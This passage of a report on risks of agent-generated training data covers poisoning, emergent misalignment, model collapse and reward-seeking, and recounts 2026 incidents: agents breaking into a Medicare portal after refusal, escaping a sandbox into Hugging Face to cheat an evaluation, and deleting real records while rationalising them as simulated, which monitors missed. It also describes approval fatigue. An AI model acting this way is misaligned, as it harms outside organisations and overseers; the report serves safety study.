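where B and A are two thin grids, α sets the strength of the correction and r, the rank, sets how thin they are. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, but at rank 8 the correction needs only 64,000. So tight a correction may not be able to reproduce the teacher's digits without also picking up the trait.

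Nief and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the opening instruction that identifies the model. Removing that instruction at test time cut the rank 32 figure to 12.9 per cent, but naming ChatGPT instead of Qwen in both training and testing raised the figure at rank 8 to 97.9 per cent.

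These results show that subliminal learning is fragile, at least in small open models. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, left it out of their experiments because they could not produce it reliably. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through an OpenAI service whose methods are not public. Nief and colleagues could not examine those cases. LoRA is also a very common way to adapt a model. A developer who trains every parameter probably faces less risk from subliminal learning, but one who uses LoRA would do well to test for it.

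The evidence is stronger for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The models went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, so the code alone cannot fully explain it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises one account, which is that becoming generally malicious is an easier way for a model to fit such data than learning to be malicious only about code.

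A security expert could spot insecure code, but other data is harder to judge by reading it. Reddy and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues (2024) picked 100 harmless examples by their likely effect on a model's parameters. After the model was trained on these, more than 70 per cent of attempts to make it misbehave succeeded, compared with 13 per cent after training on 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Other researchers have weakened models' safeguards by training the models on the Alpaca dataset, which its developers made with no ill intent.

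Training on harmless-looking data can also make a model broadly misaligned. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites work that produced this effect with individually innocuous biographical facts. In the paper's own stress test, a Claude model acting on instructions wrote training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

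Training data can also make a model behave badly without malice or trickery. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on advice that was good in its original context, such as telling scientists to keep and share their research data. The models then applied the same advice to the personal data of mobile app users. The share of privacy questions they answered badly rose from between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent before training to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent afterwards. Examples about choosing farm animals by sex had a larger effect, raising the rate of bad answers to questions about equality between men and women from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29.2 and 51.1 per cent.

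Unlike emergent misalignment, this damage was narrow. On a standard test for broad misalignment, the same models gave bad answers at most 2 per cent of the time, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen nothing wrong. Part of the effect arose because the questions that had revealed the damage were worded like the training examples, but rephrasing them only reduced the effect.

Adding examples of good behaviour to the training data may not fix the problem. Bakman and colleagues found that general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original data four to one, but examples about users' privacy did. A developer would therefore have to guess which subject was at risk. Mixing in other data has also suppressed emergent misalignment on the usual test, but according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, the misbehaviour returned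 when prompts resembled the original training context.

### The loss of variety and accuracy

Another risk arises when models learn from the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and the text later became nonsense. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

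Suppose, for example, that each generation draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, measures their spread and passes on a new bell curve with that spread. A sample usually misses some of the extremes, so if each generation measures variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, its estimate is 1 per cent too low on average. No single generation makes a noticeable mistake, but after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37 per cent.

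This procedure throws away the original data, which a sensible developer would not do. Shumailov and colleagues found that the damage was much smaller when each round kept a tenth of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the earlier data and adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it was ten times as large after ten generations. When each generation kept all the earlier data, real and synthetic, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times its starting value. The paper's experiments with language models were consistent with these results.

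By 2025 the debate had shifted to what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions relied on unrealistic conditions. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that, in some settings, even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two positions are compatible because keeping real data can prevent a runaway decline without making synthetic data as useful as real data.

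The agents of 2026 also differ from Shumailov's procedure in that something usually checks their output. In Absolute Zero, for example, Python supplies the right answers, which adds information the model did not have. A check by the model itself is much less useful, as Li, Sun and Deng found when they retrained their judge on its own verdicts. Explorer-Zero did best with self-made tasks followed by human-made ones, which fits the advice to keep real data.

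Training data may also pass an accuracy check and still lack variety. Anthropic's agents could search the web and try any method, yet 98 per cent of their proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Nearly three-quarters of all their methods trained the target model on its own output.

Training of this kind can change a model's behaviour for better or worse even when the model doesn't collapse. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself. For example, the model might answer a question several times and then train on the answer it is most confident in. They applied seven such methods to 108 models they had deliberately made faulty. The training mostly reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task measures success) and emergent misalignment. But it tended to increase sycophancy, which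 fell in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani also prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, keeping only the best-scoring of several answers makes a model's output worse, and choosing from more answers makes it worse still. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and the judge always scores flattery higher. With four answers to choose from, the chosen one is flattering unless all four are honest, so the share of flattery rises from 50 to 94 per cent. In their experiments, selection explained only part of the change. Training a model on its own answers without selection accounted for much of the reduction in the other faults, so a developer cannot make the training neutral just by fixing the judge.

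### Habits that the training rewards by accident

In reinforcement learning, selection is the whole point, and it acts on every habit that happens to go along with a high score. Researchers have begun to describe this with equations from the study of evolution. In the simplest version, if *p* is the share of a model's attempts that show a habit, and *a* is the extra reward those attempts earn on average, then

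$$
\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,a\,p(1-p)
$$

where *k* is the speed of learning. A habit spreads faster if it pays better, but also if it is already fairly common. With the same advantage, a habit that appears in half of all attempts grows about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1 per cent.

Such equations can be useful in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training the language model Beam, uses a related equation to estimate how much each part of the reward would rise. The developers set the equation's one adjustable constant from a single training run, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results of 318 runs. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that removed unwanted habits they had already noticed and could count, such as needless formatting.

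Habits that nobody is counting are harder to deal with. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

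Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training steps evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 steps of practice. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets ten. Trying to please the grader can be rewarded in all 10,000 steps in both cases, so its advantage over specialised tricks grows as training becomes more varied. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that a rarer initial tendency needs more variety before it takes over. A comment on that post points out that the argument works only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

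Researchers have not settled whether real models behave like this. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader favored one thing and some other authority, such as its users, favored another. Apollo reported that production reinforcement learning, the kind companies use for released models, increases reward-seeking. On 4 December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same test showed no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this stage of training. This was one replication on a different model, done during a training course, so it does not refute the original result, but it suggests that the effect may depend on how a developer trains its models.

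Data-generating agents can cheaply produce thousands of different training environments, and developers want that variety because it prevents a model from becoming narrow. If the prediction is right, the same variety might also teach the model to pay attention to its grader above all, even though nobody chose that as a data-generation objective. Developers could not detect the problem by examining any single task in the collection.

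### Predicting harm from data and tracing it back

Developers would avoid much of this if they could predict a dataset's effects before using it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this is possible, using more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour. The researchers knew the answers because they had run the training.

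Leading models did badly when they were only asked to read samples of the data and estimate the probability of harm. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster rates a harmful case as riskier than a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and those that had to predict the effects of their own training did worse than guessing.

A more structured method reached 0.801. One model explores the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly the data pushes towards a given misbehaviour and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula combines the two ratings with how often the given misbehaviour appeared in other training runs and how prone the model was to it before training. Most of the predictive power came from the rating for misbehaviour in general.

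The method was right 69.7 per cent of the time on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. This is well above chance, but the method would be hard to rely on. Only about 22 per cent of the original cases were harmful. If the method is equally accurate on both kinds, then out of 1,000 such cases it would catch 153 of the 220 harmful ones and raise 236 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The datasets it inspected had only 1,000 examples each, and the researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the method to clean a real dataset, the trained models usually did better on such questions but hardly any better in Petri's open-ended conversations. The researchers also tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

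The effect of a dataset is also hard to forecast because it depends on the data it is mixed with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that a model trained only on faulty examples misbehaved 7 per cent of the time, about as often as an untrained one. When the researchers added enough clean examples to reduce the faulty share to a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 16 per cent.

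This happened because all the faulty examples shared a distinctive instruction. Without other examples for comparison, the model could not learn that the fault depended on that instruction. The clean examples lacked the instruction, so adding them taught the model to misbehave only when it appeared. These were small models and purpose-built datasets, but the result undermines the practice of approving each batch of data separately. Two batches could each pass and still do harm together, and an outside inspector who saw only one of them could not detect the problem.

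Tracing instead starts from a known harm and looks for the training examples behind it. Training on an example shifts a model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient. Reddy and colleagues compare that direction with the one a harmful response would produce, on the theory that examples with similar gradients are partly responsible for the harm. They tested this on the insecure code from the work on emergent misalignment, mixed with similar but secure code. On a scale where 0.5 again means guessing, the method scored 0.865 on a Mistral model but only 0.604 on a Qwen model, so its performance can vary widely between models.

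The method is fast enough for real datasets. Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of a public training set in about an hour on eight high-end chips. They then removed the fifth of the examples that pointed most strongly towards unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were up to 22 per cent less vulnerable to a standard automated attack and kept most of their abilities. The discarded examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which few human reviewers would have thought to remove. But the method needs examples of the harmful responses first, so it can only look for causes of harms that somebody has already recognised.

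## What happens when agents reach into other people's systems and data?

A data-generating agent often gets its material from other people's systems, so it can also harm people who never use the model it helps to train. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for research and testing broke into the systems of several outside organisations. An agent can also break the law by copying a public web page, since this may infringe the privacy or copyright of the people who wrote it.

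### Why an agent goes further than its operator meant

Instructions to an agent usually describe the desired result but few limits on how to get it. An employee asked to find out what a government spends on medicines knows not to break into the government's servers. An agent's operator may assume the agent knows this too, and never write it down.

Agents also tend to have more access than they need. If the company with the invoice tasks gives its agent an employee's login to read invoices, that login may also give it access to payroll records. The agent could then use real salaries to make its tasks realistic without violating the instruction "write harder invoice tasks".

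Persistence makes both problems worse. Developers want an agent to try another route when the first one fails, since a long task would otherwise end at the first broken link. But a broken link and a refusal of access can both reach the agent as error messages. If the agent tries to work around every error, it will sometimes bypass a restriction that somebody put there on purpose.

### The Medicare portal

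According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), OpenAI's research team was using an agent to research public spending on medicines in June 2026. The agent was internal and did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from e-mails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament.

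| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turns to the Medicare statistics portal of another agency, Services Australia, breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody notices the message that day. |
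| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find it in a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report. |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses the breach at a press conference. |

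The Australian government therefore heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it, and Services Australia had not detected it. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the health statistics the agent accessed were aggregate figures.

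Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), and the government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator. After one agency would not give it the data, the agent went looking for another, and that is at least as worrying as the breach itself.

### Hugging Face

The July intrusion began when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*, explains that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity. The models were supposed to stay inside a restricted environment, but they got onto the internet and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.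 Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, says the aim was to cheat on the evaluation.

This time the victim, Hugging Face, detected the intrusion and used its own AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI later said that four services had been compromised, as CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* notes. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is some comfort to its customers, but internal research is also where a developer is likely to run its data-generating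 agents.

### Four Claude incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, a review it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It wrote to the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A much larger scan found no others as serious.

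In all four cases, the task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a mistake in an environment built by an outside partner. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
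| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Broke in after it had tried to abandon the task and could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target; it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen outside systems, which ran harmful software that it had published, and a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
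| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) says that the Opus 4.6 version also read personal information.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they met was simulated. It has since withdrawn that judgment. In its later assessment, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, which favours whatever lets the model continue, and recklessness in pursuit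 of the task. It searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted its conclusion that nothing was real. A newer type of monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

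Isolating the agent properly would have prevented all four incidents, but some tasks need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar test, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

As far as the published accounts show, nobody had asked any of these agents to produce training data. The Medicare agent comes closest, because it was collecting data for a research question. The Hugging Face and Claude cases were tests of hacking ability in which the developers had told the models to attack something, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent writing exam questions would break into other people's systems. But in each case the developer relied on a boundary it had not set or had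 not checked well enough, and did not stop the agent in time. The problem might be harder to spot in data collection, because visiting unfamiliar websites is part of the agent's job and another visit would not look suspicious.

### Who controls data that an agent chose to collect

Most data collection involves no break-in, and the main constraints on it are privacy and copyright law. Suppose a company in Germany tells an agent to "improve medical question answering". The agent finds that the target model does badly on questions about living with a long illness. It comes across a forum where patients tell their stories, and plans to turn 40,000 posts into questions and answers.

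The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A post published under a username is still covered if its details reveal who wrote it. The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how the data is processed. An agent is legally neither a person nor an organisation, so the controller is the company rather than the agent.

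This answers the question of who is responsible but raises another problem. In 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that the controller has to decide the essential means of processing. These include what data to process, whose data, for how long and who may see it, but not technical details such as the choice of software. The agent decided the first two when it picked the forum, and the company remains responsible for that decision even though none of its staff made it.

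The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a similar law, published a report with its early views on agentic AI in January 2026. The report is not formal guidance, but the ICO is clear that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The ICO also warns that agents make it harder to tell controllers from processors, the law's term for suppliers that handle data on a controller's instructions. If the German company rents its agent from a supplier, the supplier is normally a processor, but if it keeps the patients' stories to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. Someone at the company has to settle this in the contract before the agent starts.

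### When the agent chooses the purpose

Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. In a 2013 opinion, the EDPB's predecessor gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. "Improve medical question answering" is also too vague, because it could cover a tool for doctors, a symptom checker or an insurer's chatbot. A patient might accept one of these and object strongly to another. The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the particular risks of agents, because a broad purpose lets an agent take on open-ended work.

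The company could instead specify that it wants to train a model to answer adults' questions about the side effects of diabetes medicines, for use in its own app. The agent can then choose topics and question types within that purpose. If it notices halfway through that the stories also show which patients are likely to stop taking their medicine, and starts a second dataset to predict this, that is a new purpose, and a person has to compare it with the original one. That person must be what Baum and Laux call a gate, not a switch, and must consider how sensitive the data is, what patients would expect and how the new use could affect them.

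### Whether the company may use the stories at all

Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis. Companies that collect data from the web usually rely on legitimate interests, and in *Opinion 28/2024* the EDPB accepted that AI model developers can sometimes do so. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the patients' interests and rights must not outweigh it. Of these tests, an agent is most likely to skip necessity. Medical textbooks or paid volunteers might produce questions nearly as good, but an agent that optimises for a benchmark score has no reason to prefer them.

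The GDPR has stricter rules for health information. It prohibits using this information unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests are not such an exception. The company could ask for explicit consent. Some scientific research has an exception under EU or national law, but a commercial project cannot assume that it qualifies. The remaining option is the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice read that phrase narrowly in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, holding that the person must have clearly intended to make the information available to the general public. A patient who posts in the members' section of a forum has not shown that intention, and a woman who describes her mother's dementia cannot make that decision for her mother. The court also held that if someone collects sensitive and other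 data together in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, gives more practical advice in its 2025 recommendations on collecting web data for AI. It tells developers to define precise criteria in advance and to leave out sites that object through technical means. It also says they should consider excluding some kinds of site altogether, such as health forums.

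The agent should therefore stop when it finds the forum, before it copies anything. A person would then have to assess the risks in writing, which the GDPR requires for large-scale use of health data, and decide whether any exception applies. Probably none applies to most of these posts unless the patients consent. If the company went ahead, it would have to inform the patients, or publish a notice if contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort.

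### When a patient wants a story deleted

Suppose the patients consented and one later withdraws her consent. The company must delete her personal data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. But the agent has already turned her post into a question, a reference answer, a rubric and three reworded versions, and a model has trained on them.

The duty extends to those later items if they still relate to her. A question about the usual dose of a common drug no longer does, but one about a 34-year-old teacher with a rare blood disease in a small Bavarian town does, even if it contains none of her original words. A search for copied text would miss the second question, so the company needs a record of where each item came from and every step that changed it, known as lineage, and a person to judge the doubtful cases.

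Data is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it, because deleting an item from the dataset doesn't change the model's parameters. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a company has processed data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the dataset or, in serious cases, the model. A pause between generation and training at least lets the company handle early requests while deletion is still simple.

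### Copyright and the right to opt out

Privacy law protects the person a story is about, and copyright protects whoever wrote it. Even a short post can qualify for copyright if it is original enough, and the forum's operator may hold separate rights in the whole collection of posts.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and other material to find patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightholders cannot opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including the German company, but only if the rightholder has not expressly reserved the right. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

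German courts have disagreed about whether software can read an opt-out written in ordinary language. A photographer sued LAION, a German non-profit, for using one of his pictures to build a public dataset. The website's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated collection. In 2024 a Hamburg court decided for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that ordinary language might be enough for an opt-out. The appeal court also decided for LAION, in December 2025, but was not satisfied that software could have understood such a notice in 2021, when LAION made its copy. This defence is much weaker for an agent built on a language model, because an operator whose agent can understand a patient's account of chemotherapy would struggle to argue that it could not understand "no scraping".

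Before the run, the company's lawyers should decide which signals count as an opt-out, and the agent should apply their rule without looking for ways around it. Both exceptions also require lawful access, so neither could apply if the agent got into the members' section the way OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal.

### Whether synthetic stories escape the rules

The agent might propose writing synthetic patient stories based on the real ones, training on those and deleting the originals. The rules on collection would still apply, because the agent has to copy and process the real stories to imitate them. But if nobody could reasonably identify a patient from the synthetic stories, those stories are anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to their use.

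Changing names and dates is rarely enough to hide a person's identity. A rare disease, an unusual job and an approximate age may together identify someone, even if none of them would alone. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested synthetic versions of tables of personal records. People with unusual records often remained exposed, and it was hard to predict which ones. Synthetic text has similar problems. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that had trained on private records and then written synthetic text. Someone who saw only the synthetic text could tell, better than chance, whether a particular record had been in the training data. If the records are posts from a forum about one illness, knowing that a person's posts were included is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

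Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that one person's data can have only a limited effect on the output. If *D* and *D′* are two collections that differ only in one person's data, and *M* is the program that makes the synthetic stories, then for any set *S* of possible outputs

$$
\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]
$$

The smaller ε is, the less the output can reveal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient's data was in the collection. With ε = 0.1, seeing the synthetic stories can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 per cent. But the guarantee depends on what the program counts as one person's data. If it protects each post separately and the patient wrote 20, the effective ε for her is 2, and the estimate could rise to 88 per cent. Protecting posts separately therefore gives the weakest guarantee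 to the people who write most, who on a patients' forum are often the most seriously ill.

An agent that only asks a language model to retell a story without identifying details provides no such guarantee. Adding enough noise also tends to blur rare cases first, and these may be the cases the company wanted from the forum. A person has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and someone should try to re-identify patients from the output before anybody trains on it. Whether the output counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. In a 2025 case involving the EU's bank resolution authority, the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and not for one that cannot. While the company keeps the forum posts, it can match synthetic stories to their originals more easily than an outsider could.

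Copyright is a little less restrictive, because it protects how a patient tells a story, not the medical facts in it. A new question about the same side effect is generally free to use, but a close paraphrase of the post may not be. Memorised text is also a risk. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this.

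The company would take less risk if its agent invented patients based on licensed medical literature and never opened the forum. But the model writing the stories may have trained on similar forums, so someone would still need to check that the stories don't describe real patients.

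## How can people oversee more data than they can read?

A company with ten million synthetic patient stories cannot read them all. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for about 170 people. The usual solution is to read a random sample.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of the items is faulty and a reviewer picks *n* items at random. Each item has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty item has to bring that figure down to 0.05:

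$$
(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}
$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*.

If one item in 100 is faulty, the reviewer must check 300 items, which takes ten hours. If 250 items in ten million are faulty, the fault rate *p* is 0.000025 and the reviewer must check 120,000 items. That would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and turn up perhaps three faulty items. Even 250 faulty items can do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text the models were also trained on.

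The formula also shows that a clean sample can leave many faults undetected in a large dataset. A reviewer who reads 3,000 items and finds nothing wrong can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. A dataset of ten million items could still contain almost 10,000 faulty ones.

Sampling takes much less work if the reviewer has reason to suspect one version of the recipe. Suppose all 250 bad items came from a version that produced 50,000 items. One in 200 of its items is then faulty, so reading 600 of them is enough, which takes 20 hours. But if the dataset came from 200 such versions and the reviewer doesn't know which one is at fault, reading 600 items from each adds up to 120,000 again.

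Reading more items doesn't help when each item is sound and the fault lies in the set as a whole. Suppose every fraudulent invoice in a set of invoice tasks comes from a foreign supplier. Each invoice is realistic and each answer is correct, so *p* is zero and a sample of any size would contain no faulty items, yet a model trained on the set could learn to distrust foreign suppliers. A reviewer could catch this by counting suppliers by country, since 400 random items are enough to estimate a share to within about five percentage points. But the reviewer has to think of checking that, and nobody knows what to count when a trait passes through sequences of random numbers.

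### Approving the recipe instead of the items

People can review the decisions that produce the data instead of reading every item. A person approves the purpose, the sources and the acceptance criterion before the run, and the agent has to ask before it changes any of them. Each approval then covers every item that follows, which is a much better use of the reviewer's time, provided the reviewer pays attention.

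Coding agents provide the best recent evidence on how closely people check what they approve. Claude Code used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports the same problem at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and by June 2026 nearly half of command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt.

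A high approval rate could mean that most commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research firm recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

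The classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier had let through. A company that used both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so people with more at stake might do better, but they would have to do much better to change the conclusion. If data reviewers noticed faults as rarely as these testers did, the sample of 120,000 items would have to grow to about 880,000.

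Part of the problem is fatigue, and part is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite good reason to doubt it. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight mentions this bias by name. Training does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken an AI course diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others.

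When Claude Code presents a plan for approval instead of a single command, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. This suggests that people read the plans, though not necessarily that they judge them better, since plans may contain more to disagree with. A recipe change is more like a plan than a command, but approval requests would have to stay rare. Autodata's outer loop accepted 126 changes to its agent's instructions in one search, and an engineer who had to approve all of them would probably end up like the testers. It makes more sense to stop the run only for changes to the purpose, the sources or the acceptance criterion, and to show the engineer items the agent didn't pick, from before and after the change.

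Even an attentive engineer can miss the effect of a change. For example, the removal of Autodata's criteria for deducting marks could easily have looked like a sensible simplification in a list of edits.

### Limits and tests that the agent cannot influence

Caps on volume, computing power and sources limit how much an agent can produce before somebody looks, but they don't find faults. A list of permitted sources would have kept the medical agent out of the patients' forum. A cap has to work outside the agent, for example by refusing it further computing time. A limit that exists only in the prompt, like Autodata's limit on rounds, may not hold. Even an enforced cap on volume offers little protection against a fault that needs only 250 items.

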